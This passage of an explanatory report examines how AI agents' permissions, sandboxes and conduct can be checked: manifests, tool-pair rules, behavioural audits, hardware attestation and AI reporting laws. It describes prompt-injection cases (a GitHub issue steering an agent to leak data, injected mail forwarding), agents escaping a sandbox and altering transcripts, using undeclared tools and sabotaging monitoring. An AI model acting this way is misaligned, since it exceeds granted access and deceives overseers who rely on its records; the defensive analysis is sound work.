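| Left open by enforcement | Attempts at each action in a test mailbox | Read, send |
| Used | The mail provider's log | Read, send |

The company issued a token that allows everything, and a separate filter blocks deletion. The log for the past month contains thousands of reads and two sent messages.

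A script can make these comparisons once someone has matched the different names that the tool and the mail provider use for the same permission:

- **Granted but not declared:** send and delete. The company gave the tool more access than it asked for.
- **Granted but blocked:** delete. The excess does no harm as long as the filter works.
- **Used but not declared:** send. The declaration was wrong, or somebody has hijacked the tool.
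- **Granted but not used:** delete. The company can probably remove it.

The script cannot determine whether the two sent messages were legitimate or which permissions the tool needs. Someone could estimate the needed permissions from the tool's code, as *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did automatically for 789 cloud applications. Developers had granted these applications 538,390 permissions, but the analysis found that they needed only 1,896. Much of the excess came from wildcards, which are single entries that can grant many permissions.

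*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) includes excessive permissions among 38 demonstrated threats to MCP systems. *MAP* (2026) describes how this happens with databases, where a server that only reads data for reports may use an account that can also change it, especially when several services share the account.

The access an agent needs also depends on the request, so *SkillScope* (2026) defines excessive access relative to the user's current task. The email tool needs permission to send when the user asks for a reply, but not for a summary. Limits this precise would change with every task, so M in the cost model would grow as fast as the number of runs.

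The log is also an incomplete guide, because it records only what the tool happened to do. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied 6,309 agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. About half showed signs that they could run commands on the user's machine, but only 518 (8%) did so in a test session.

Only 770 of these skills listed any tools, out of 6,061 with a readable header, and 457 of those lists (59%) left out something the skill could do. Even an accurate list would not have restricted the skill, because listing a tool only lets it run without a confirmation prompt. The count of incomplete lists is rough because it relies on an AI scanner's estimates of what each skill could do. Some of the researchers belong to the company that built the scanner, and nobody outside that company has evaluated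 it.

### What Android permissions showed

Similar questions arose with Android fifteen years ago. Each app had to declare its permissions, the user saw the list before installing the app, and the operating system blocked everything else.

For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues built a program that found which system functions an app called and looked up the permissions those functions required. About a third of the 940 apps they checked requested more permissions than they used. More than half of those apps had just one unnecessary permission, and only 6% had more than four.

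The developers seemed to be trying to request only the permissions they needed, but the documentation was poor. It listed permission requirements for 78 functions, while the researchers found through testing that 1,259 had them.

Users were a weaker safeguard. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of the app's permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such people could warn others in their reviews.

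The method of comparing requests with code also applies to tool servers, as does the need for good documentation. The poor results for users are a reason to worry about AgentBound, which relies on someone to approve each folder and address. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts gives little reason to think people have become more careful since.

The kind of mistake developers make probably depends on whether anything enforces the declaration. An Android app could not use a permission it had not requested, so developers requested too many. Skills can do things that their authors never declared, and the authors more often declare too little. If marketplaces enforced the declarations, authors would have to correct the omissions, and some would probably request more than they need.

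An Android app's code largely determines what the app can do with its permissions, whereas an agent decides how to use its permissions as it runs, partly based on emails and web pages that strangers may have written.

### Harm that a correct manifest permits

Even if all four lists match, the agent can do harm with the permissions it has, for example by combining them. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that had permission to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages. An attacker hid an instruction in a GitHub issue, a public comment on a software project. When the agent read the issue, the instruction entered its history and could later direct it to send information to a recipient of the attacker's choice. Both permissions were reasonable, but the user had never agreed to that message.

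Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose a rule for each ordered pair of tools. Formally, a function ρ assigns "allow", "deny" or "audit" to every pair, depending on whether the second tool may run after the first in the same run. For example:

ρ(read_file, send_email) = deny

ρ(send_email, read_file) = allow

The agent may send an email before it reads a file, but not after. This is Schneider's policy on files and messages, written as a table entry, and a gate can enforce it in the same way.

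However, someone has to fill in the table. The airline agent's 14 tools make 196 ordered pairs, and 100 tools would make 10,000. Grouping tools under labels such as "reads private data" and "sends data out" would greatly reduce the work.

The rule also stops an agent from emailing a report that its user asked it to send. Setting the pair to "audit" avoids this, but then somebody has to review those cases, as in a behavioural audit. The rule covers only one run, so an agent could also save a file's contents in one run and send them in the next. Acharya and Gupta have not built their system, so nobody knows how often these problems would arise.

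The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Pandey and colleagues found all three in 628 of their 6,309 skills and suggest that reviewers read these by hand. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 210 hours, compared with 2,100 for the whole collection.

Reviewing skills or servers separately will miss risks that arise only when a user installs several. The Model Context Protocol blog notes that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the agent's other tools. Adding a tool is therefore a reason to recheck the whole set.

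Permissions can also accumulate. Acharya and Gupta describe a server that expands its tools' powers gradually, so that each change looks minor. They suggest storing a hash, a short code computed from a tool's definition, when the user approves the tool, and recomputing it before every use. If the two hashes differ, the definition has changed. This check takes almost no computation, but it can't detect a server that changes its program while keeping the same definition. It also doesn't help if the user approves every change.

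Removing old permissions seems to get less attention than granting new ones. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers, most on the security of AI agents, and identifies revoking permissions as one of the field's weak areas. A company could use a script to list every permission unused for 90 days, although some of these may be for an annual task. Acharya and Gupta also propose permissions with an expiry date, which would lapse unless someone renewed them.

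Finally, an agent can use a single permission for a bad purpose. In a test of *SkillGuard* (2026), which enforces manifests for skills, an agent received an injected instruction to forward every email in an inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". SkillGuard could not stop this because it required only permissions that the email skill's manifest already allowed for normal sending. In another test, the agent was instructed to replace politically sensitive words in a document, which requires only the permissions for ordinary editing.

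SkillGuard suggests limiting which web addresses a skill can contact. This would stop some attacks, but it might not stop mail forwarding, because forwarded mail may go through the same mail service as legitimate mail. A list of permitted recipients would stop the forwarding, but the user could then write only to people on the list. File permissions would not distinguish the political edits from ordinary ones, so someone would have to review the text.

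### Testing agents against what they declare

Companies can also test whether an agent keeps to its declaration. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, an open-source tool that does this for agents that delegate work to one another. Each agent publishes a description of its skills, which other agents use to decide where to send a task.

AgentTrust writes test requests based on the description. For an agent that declares that it looks up current weather, it uses three kinds:

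| Kind of request | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Within the declared skill | "What's the weather in Paris?" | Look it up and answer |
| Clearly outside it | Schedule a meeting for tomorrow | Refuse |
| Nearly within it | "How much snow did Boston get last winter?" | Refuse, because this is historical data |

An AI judge scores each written answer from 0 to 1. If AgentTrust can access the agent's internal records, it also checks which tools the agent used. An agent that uses a declared tool for a request it should have refused loses half its score for that request. Using an undeclared tool even once reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero.

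The records can reveal violations that an auditor who saw only the agent's answers could easily miss. An agent might use an undeclared tool to work on a request, then reply that it can only help with the weather. It might also answer a question about today's weather from what it learned in training instead of looking it up.

According to Red Hat, violations cluster around requests just outside the declared skill. These are also the hardest to judge. A script can detect that the agent used a tool, but deciding whether last winter's snow counts as "current weather conditions" takes judgment. AgentTrust leaves such decisions to a language model, and Red Hat acknowledges that the model may share the agent's blind spots. The post gives no error rates.

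AgentTrust so far tests only single exchanges, and it works best for agents with few tools. It finds violations only afterwards, though Red Hat sees enforcement during the run as the next step. As with a random sample of runs, a company must repeat the tests whenever the agent changes. By the rule of three, 59 correct refusals in a row would put the rate of overstepping on such requests below about 1 in 20, but real users may ask for things the tests never covered.

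## Hardware attestation of an agent's sandbox

Most of the architectural checks described so far need access to the machine. Suppose the online shop pays an outside company to run its email agent. The company promises that the agent can connect only to the shop's order database, its mail server and a courier's tracking website. The shop can't enter the company's data centre to test this. Even if the company sends a copy of its network policy, the shop can't tell whether any machine applies it.

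Attestation lets the shop check the agent's sandbox from outside. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and NVIDIA's recent AI chips extend this protection to the hardware that runs the model.

### How the shop checks the sandbox

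The agent's image is a file that contains the operating system, the harness, the tool list and the network rules. The check has five steps:

1. The shop, or an auditor it trusts, inspects the image and computes its hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. This hash becomes the reference value.
2. The company loads the image into a TEE. The hardware computes the hash of what it loads, and this is the measurement.
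3. The shop sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
4. The hardware puts the measurement and the challenge into a report and signs it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The secret key stays in the hardware, and the manufacturer vouches for the public key.
5. The shop checks the report.

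The shop accepts the report only if the signature on the measurement m and the challenge c is valid, c is the number the shop just sent, and m equals the reference value. Without the challenge, the company could save one good report and resend it after changing the software.

The company could also answer the challenge from a machine that would pass the check and process the emails on another. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that prevents this. Omega's signed report also covers an encryption key that the attested machine has just generated, and the user encrypts requests so that only that machine can read them.

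Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested whether such checks detect tampering. They used attestation to prove that an agent's answer had passed through a particular guardrail, a program that screens answers for problems. They modified the guardrail's code ten times, the signed report 100 times and the agent's answer 100 times, and the check detected every change. Producing a report took about 0.1 seconds and checking it took 0.005 seconds. So once the shop has a reference value, the cost of checking one change (k in the cost model) is close to zero.

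### Which changes alter the measurement

| Change | New measurement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company adds a fourth address to the network rules | Yes | The rules are in the image |
| The company adds a tool to the fixed list | Yes | The list is in the image |
| The company installs a harmless security update | Yes | Any change to the image changes its hash |
| The agent downloads another tool while it runs | No | The hardware measured the image at launch |
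| A tracking page contains new instructions | No | The agent reads the page after launch |
| The agent rents its model from a supplier, who replaces it | No | The model runs on another machine |
| Someone points the mail server's name at another machine | No | The rules still contain the same name |

Instructions on a web page can change the agent's behaviour as much as a new tool could, but the attestation report would stay the same. The network limit still applies whatever the page tells the agent to do, but the agent might break the rule against sharing customer data improperly, which attestation does not check.

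Designers can leave fewer changes unmeasured. Omega measures each model, agent program and policy when it loads them and adds the results to its report. Jin and colleagues leave the developer's agent unmeasured to keep its design secret. They warn that such an agent might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE, and suggest letting the developer load only prompts. Their test agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the report covered the program that called the model but not the model itself.

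*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting conduct as well. Its system, AEGIS, derives constraints from the job an agent is permitted to do and attests whether the agent's observed actions satisfied them. An auditor could then be confident that nobody had altered the check, but would still need to know how often the check misses violations.

### Binding an agent's identity to its tools

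In a March 2026 proposal, Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, concentrates on agents that acquire tools after somebody has approved them. An agent with permission to write and test code might add a web browser from a plugin marketplace, for example, and its login credentials would keep working. Zhou sets three requirements for governing agents:

1. Capability integrity: an agent's identity is tied to its model and its complete tool list, and any change cancels its credentials until a person or organisation approves it again.
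2. Behavioural verifiability: others can check that the agent really ran the model it declares.
3. Interaction auditability: every exchange with people or other agents leaves a record that reveals later tampering.

To meet the first requirement, the agent carries a certificate containing a hash of its tool list, including each tool's version, code and permissions. As in Acharya and Gupta's proposal for single tools, a program recomputes the hash before allowing access. The hash excludes conversations and memories, so the agent does not need a new certificate for every task.

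Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so the computing is negligible. If someone spent 20 minutes reviewing each update at $72 an hour, though, the reviews would cost about $12,500 a year. Zhou suggests certificates that accept a range of versions and renew automatically. This would save most of that money, but it would also let through a harmful update within the approved range.

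For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only public details such as its name, version and accepted inputs, so the code can change without changing the hash. If a tool can run any command, the list correctly records that the agent has the tool but not which commands the agent will run.

Zhou argues that a TEE alone is not enough, because an attested agent can still acquire tools unnoticed. This is true of an agent that loads tools as it runs, but the shop's agent has a fixed list of tools inside its image, so the ordinary measurement already covers them.

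### Reproducing an agent's answers

A TEE can meet the second requirement, but most companies that rent out models over the internet don't offer one. Zhou's alternative is to run the declared model again on the recorded input and compare the two answers. This works only if the model gives nearly the same answer twice.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers on 100 prompts, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. One measure of similarity was the number of positions at which two answers had the same character, divided by the length of the longer answer. Pairs of answers averaged 0.538 when they came from the same model and 0.114 when they came from different models.

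| Model | Average similarity between its own answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Newer models have replaced these, but the spread shows how much the method depends on the model. The best single cut-off was 0.146, and Kimi K2.5's own answers averaged barely above it. At that cut-off, the detection rate was only 57 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate, so one comparison is weak evidence of a substitution.

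Repeating the comparison gives more information. If 50 randomly chosen answers all pass, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 99% confidence that the agent would fail on less than about 9% of prompts. If 200 all pass, that limit falls to about 2.3%. But an honest agent whose model varies as much as Kimi K2.5 would probably fail some of the 50 comparisons too.

An attacker could also train a model to misbehave only on rare inputs. Zhou tried this with three small open models, and replaying ten prompts exposed the altered model about 99% of the time. The extra training had also changed the models' ordinary answers. Zhou acknowledges that subtler training might be harder to detect.

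When several agents work in sequence, an agent that nobody can check undermines the rest. The next agent may process its input faithfully, but that input could have come from an undeclared model. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most reproducible models in the middle of such chains.

Zhou also built a working pipeline of five agents that used Claude models. Checking certificates and keeping records added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. The system detected all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. The overhead figure excludes replays. A replay uses about as many resources as the original run, so replaying one run in 20 would add about 5%.

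The system assumes that certificate issuers are honest and that the log's operator does not omit or reorder records. Malicious instructions in a tool's output would still reach the agent, though the records could help investigators trace them afterwards.

### What attestation costs to run

The architectural side of the cost model had no per-run term. A TEE adds one, mostly because it encrypts data moving between chips.

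Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how confidential computing affects performance. At the company Confidential.ai, they ran the same models on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, with the protection on and off. Throughput, the amount of work completed in a given time, fell by 1% to 3% on well-configured systems. It fell by 30% to 40% with common software on its standard settings, a loss they attribute to avoidable configurations. Training throughput on all eight chips fell by 10% to 13%.

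Results for NVIDIA's older H100 chip vary. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that throughput fell by 4% to 8%, with smaller losses as the chip handled more requests at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21% to 30% longer, depending on the model. Both results may be right, because throughput and waiting time are different measures.

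The settings of the trusted execution environment (TEE) affect the cost far more than the signature does. In the earlier example, the limit cost $20,000 more to build than the rule cost to write, and each review cost $0.60. If a run costs $3 to compute, a TEE overhead of 2% adds $0.06. The limit then saves $0.54 per run instead of $0.60, and the break-even point rises from 33,300 runs to about 37,000. At an overhead of 30%, the TEE would add at least $0.90 per run, which is more than the review costs, so the limit would never break even.

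Attestation takes longest when a system starts. Omega needed 8.3 seconds to attest the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent, but it can reuse these results until something changes. Attesting a user's input and output took about 0.2 seconds. These times come from a prototype that lacked part of the planned isolation between agents.

Renting a suitable machine can also cost more. Jin and colleagues had to move from a server costing about 1 cent an hour to one costing 19 cents, mainly because the TEE needed more memory. The new price was 18.5 times the old one, but the difference is only about $1,600 a year for a machine that runs constantly. Their agents answered 25% to 38% more slowly.

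### Maintaining the approved values

A matching hash is useful only if somebody knows what the approved software does. People can inspect source code, but the machine runs the binary that a compiler produces from it. To check that the approved binary came from the inspected source, the auditor compiles the source and compares the hashes. This requires a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file every time.

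Few TEE applications let a customer confirm that the running file came from the code an auditor read. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 applications from cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source projects. Only 27 provided both source code and a reference to compare with. The researchers reproduced the measurements of ten, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. For the other 91%, a customer could confirm only that a machine was running the same file as yesterday.

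Some of the obstacles are simple, such as compilers that write the current time into their output. Others are organisational, because a project may combine parts from several companies and control none of their build processes. Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, and only one treated reproducibility as a priority.

An attested build may avoid this problem. *Kettle* (2026) describes a tool that compiles software inside a TEE and produces signed evidence of the source code, the build environment and the resulting file. The auditor doesn't need to reproduce the file, but has to trust both the hardware that built it and the hardware that runs it.

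The work recurs with every release. If an expert paid $150 an hour needs two days to review each monthly release, the reviews cost about $29,000 a year, more than the $20,000 assumed for building the limit. Customers can share this expense, since a few experts can publish reference values for everyone. Urgent security updates are harder to handle, because the verifier must either approve the new version quickly or keep accepting one with a known flaw.

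Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes attestation at scale, in the service Apple announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple records the measurement of every software release in a public log from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. The user's device encrypts a request only for machines whose measurements match the log, so users don't have to check anything themselves. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, but may do so up to 90 days after a release enters the log.

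In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, including for tasks in which a model uses tools. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that the two companies made the service's hosting software open source so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

Apple's design also adds to L, the value of the legitimate work that a limit prevents. To protect privacy, the machines have no remote access for engineers and no general-purpose logging, which makes faults harder to diagnose. They also delete each request after answering it, so an auditor checking whether the model had behaved well would have no transcripts to read.

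### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report does not rule out flaws in the approved software, such as the one that let OpenAI's agents escape their sandbox. A report would also be valid if the approved network rules let the agent reach the whole internet. The shop would learn that the company had applied the rules, but someone would still have to judge whether the rules were sensible.

Attestation could prove that a guardrail had checked an answer, but the answer might still be harmful. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one guardrail recognised only 54% of unsafe content. A dishonest developer could also study the guardrail's public code and look for ways past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

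A report about one machine also doesn't rule out a second, unattested one. The shop can partly protect itself by having its order database refuse connections from any machine that cannot produce a valid report. A regulator who wants to know whether the company runs other agents elsewhere can't do the same, because the regulator doesn't control the resources those agents need.

Researchers have found side channels in the hardware, which reveal secrets through indirect signs such as timing, and ways for someone who controls the machine to interfere with its memory. Omega's design excludes physical and side-channel attacks. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of the evidence depends on the particular trusted execution environment, up-to-date reference values and trust in the manufacturer. When someone discovers a flaw,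 verifiers have to stop accepting the affected versions, so they need to follow security news even if the agent never changes.

Before sealing its own servers, Apple photographs their components, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the servers arrive. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation of the most sensitive components in Google's data centres relies on at least two independent manufacturers. An attacker who compromised one manufacturer's hardware would still have to defeat another's.

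### When the parties distrust each other

An AI company may not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want to reveal the test questions in case the company trains the model on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither side can look into. Both sides check the TEE's attestation report, then send their material encrypted. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score with a signature that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. Users can later check that they are talking to the model that earned the score, and the company might attach the signed result to its filings under EU law.

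The researchers tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Using the slower processor instead of a graphics chip raised the cost about 22 times, and the TEE then more than doubled it. The researchers needed the slower processor because their TEE did not support graphics chips. Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that a newer TEE could be far cheaper.

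Both sides still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to believe. However, this would put the model and the questions on more machines, and a flaw in any one machine could expose both.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of chips for months. The paper assumes that a state may be determined to hide violations and may not trust the companies that supply the chips. Under these assumptions, a chip's signature is weak evidence until inspectors can establish that nobody has built a secret weakness into the chip.

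The verifying state has to check whether the work the other state declares took place as described, and whether there is any undeclared work. Attestation or replaying part of the work could help with the first check. For the second, the verifier must account for all the computing in known data centres and look for hidden ones, where no chip will be sending it reports.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of gathering evidence:

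| Source of evidence | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record what the chips do | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | Compare the data with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Check that the declared work accounts for the computing used | Unsolved technical problems |
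| Whistleblowers | Report violations or hidden sites | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Reveal inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence agencies | Look for all kinds of violation | Other states may find the evidence hard to verify |

The intercepting devices and sensors would be separate from the AI chips, and both sides could inspect them before installation. Some could be added to existing data centres. But the verifier would also need small computing clusters that both sides trusted, to analyse the data and repeat parts of the declared work.

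A company that trusts Intel or AMD can check an attestation report in milliseconds, but two states that trust neither would first have to build much of the verification equipment. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance with confidence, but they expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new technology, but they depend on people telling the truth.

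## AI laws: which duties a machine can check

A government can check companies on its own territory more easily than two rival states can check each other, because it can demand records and fine a company that withholds them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that impose duties on AI developers. A script could check some of these duties in seconds, but experts could argue for months over whether a developer has met others.

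### Whom the laws cover, and from when

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

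A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

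Much of the same wording appears in New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828*, and in Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Law | Whom it covers | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, except universities' academic research | 1 January 2027 |
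| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties for the most capable models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and users of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |

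The EU dates come from *Article 113* of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models.

### Sorting the duties into four groups

Many duties combine a fact that a machine can check with a question that needs judgement. The table separates these parts where it can.

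| How to check it | Duty | Evidence the auditor needs | Reason for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document or timestamp | Publish a framework (all three states) | The web page and archived copies | The page is public |
| Document or timestamp | Publish a transparency report no later than the model's release (all three states) | The report's date and the release date | The check compares two public dates |
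| Document or timestamp | File and renew a disclosure statement (New York, Illinois) | The agency's register | The agency holds the record |
| Technical test | Build a high-risk system that can log events automatically (EU) | Logs from staged events | The tester knows what the log should contain |
| Technical test | Provide risk summaries in a machine-readable format (Illinois) | The file | A program can either read it or not |
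| Trusted log or sensor | Determine whether training exceeded 10²⁶ operations (all three states) | Records of chip use | Outsiders cannot see the training |
| Trusted log or sensor | Report an incident by the deadline (all three states) | Alerts and messages showing when staff knew | The company controls the timestamps |
| Trusted log or sensor | Keep a high-risk system's logs (EU) | The logs and an independent count of events | A deleted entry may leave no trace |
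| Judgement | Decide whether an event is a critical safety incident (all three states) | The transcripts and expert analysis | The definition depends on the degree of risk |
| Judgement | Make no materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk (all three states) | The statement and what staff knew | A true statement can mislead, and good faith is a defence |
| Judgement | Enable overseers to interpret a high-risk system's output correctly (EU) | Tests with the people who do the job | The Act sets no pass mark |
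| Judgement | Assess and mitigate systemic risks of the most capable models (EU) | Risk assessments and test results | Someone must decide what is enough |

The EU's logging duty shows how a single article can belong to several groups. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A tester could check this for an agent that screens job applications by submitting 100 invented applications and counting the log entries. But the logs must also help people identify risks and monitor the system, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data to record. A log containing only 100 timestamps would pass the tester's count but would hardly help anyone investigate a bad decision.

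Users of these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, draft compliance notes from the company BAUER GROUP. A script can check the date of the oldest entry, but it needs a separate count of events to detect deleted entries.

The 10²⁶ threshold is precise, but an outsider can only estimate whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they complete 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach the threshold after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. A regulator who knows the number of chips still needs to know how long they ran and which model they were training. Operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count toward the threshold.

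Automating the document checks would save little money under the state laws, because few companies train such models. If 15 developers each published 11 documents a year, and an official spent two hours on each at $150 an hour, reading all 165 would cost about $50,000. A behavioural audit may have to cover millions of runs. Automation could matter more for the EU's high-risk systems, which many more companies will build and use.

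### When does a 72-hour deadline start?

A program can check a reporting deadline by subtracting one time from another, but someone has to choose the start time. California allows 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York allows 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois counts only from the reasonable belief.

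Suppose an agent sabotages its developer's monitoring system:

| Event | Time | 72-hour deadline if the clock starts here |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor flags the run | Monday, 09:00 | Thursday, 09:00 |
| An engineer reads the alert and suspects sabotage | Monday, 15:00 | Thursday, 15:00 |
| Investigators establish what the agent did | Wednesday, 10:00 | Saturday, 10:00 |
| Lawyers conclude that it was a critical safety incident | Friday, 16:00 | Monday, 16:00 |

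A report filed on Saturday at 09:00 is late if the clock started on Monday but on time if it started on Wednesday or Friday. In Illinois, the company could not wait for its lawyers if the engineer or the investigators already had grounds for a reasonable belief. In New York, the safe course is to use whichever starting point comes first. None of the three laws settles whether a company has "learned" something that its monitor has flagged but no employee has read.

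Deciding whether the event counts at all can be even harder. The states' definition covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

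Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 probably fall outside this definition. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models do not seem to have deceived Anthropic. If the break-ins had counted, and the 72-hour deadline had run from when Anthropic identified the first three on 24 July, it would have expired on 27 July, three days before the company made them public.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Its agents escaped a sandbox, and METR found that agents had slightly altered some of the transcripts. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests of deception might not apply. Experts would still have to decide whether the alterations were deceptive and whether they showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, because neither can be determined from timestamps.

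The deadlines also give companies little reason to look for incidents. Anthropic's fourth break-in happened in January, but staff didn't find it until August, so a deadline counted from when the company learns of an incident would not have started running until then. A regulator could instead count from a monitor's first severe alert, which a machine could check if the alert log were reliable, but companies might then choose less sensitive monitors.

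A company unsure whether an event qualifies can file a report anyway. The report is short, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company can amend it later. If filing takes $5,000 of staff time and the fine for failing to report is $1 million, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance of being fined for not filing exceeds 0.5%. The agency would receive more false alarms, but it would also hear about doubtful cases while the evidence was fresh.

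### Complying with one's own framework

All three states can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. How easily an auditor can check this depends on how precisely the developer wrote it. Consider two possible promises about a model's weights, the numbers that a company would lose if someone stole the model:

- "We take appropriate measures to protect unreleased weights."
- "Copying unreleased weights requires approval from two officers, and we test this control every month."

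To check the second promise, an auditor can try to copy the weights with only one approval and ask for the twelve test reports. If the August report is missing, the company has broken its framework. It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a breach of the first promise. A company with good security therefore takes on more legal risk by describing it precisely, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer the vague version.

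Numerical promises carry the same risk. If a company's agents run 10 million times, a promise to monitor every run is broken by one miss, while a promise to monitor 99.9% allows 10,000. If the company promises to monitor runs "where appropriate", it can miss almost any number. It could also pass every check by making precise but trivial promises, such as reviewing the framework every January.

California's law does little to prevent this. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly stronger, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of ten topics, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. Someone still has to judge how much detail is enough.

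The laws contain some protection against empty frameworks. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so critics can compare the versions. It also must not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. Pozza, Scott and White also report in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can write regulations. If its powers extend this far, the office could require at least one measurable commitment for each topic. It could also be lenient about small breaches that companies report themselves, which would make precise promises less risky.

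The fines may have little effect on how developers word their promises. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. A company that wants to reassure its customers may accept that risk and make precise promises.

### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois SB 315 requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. California and New York have no such requirement.

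The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. The report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain the audit's methods. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

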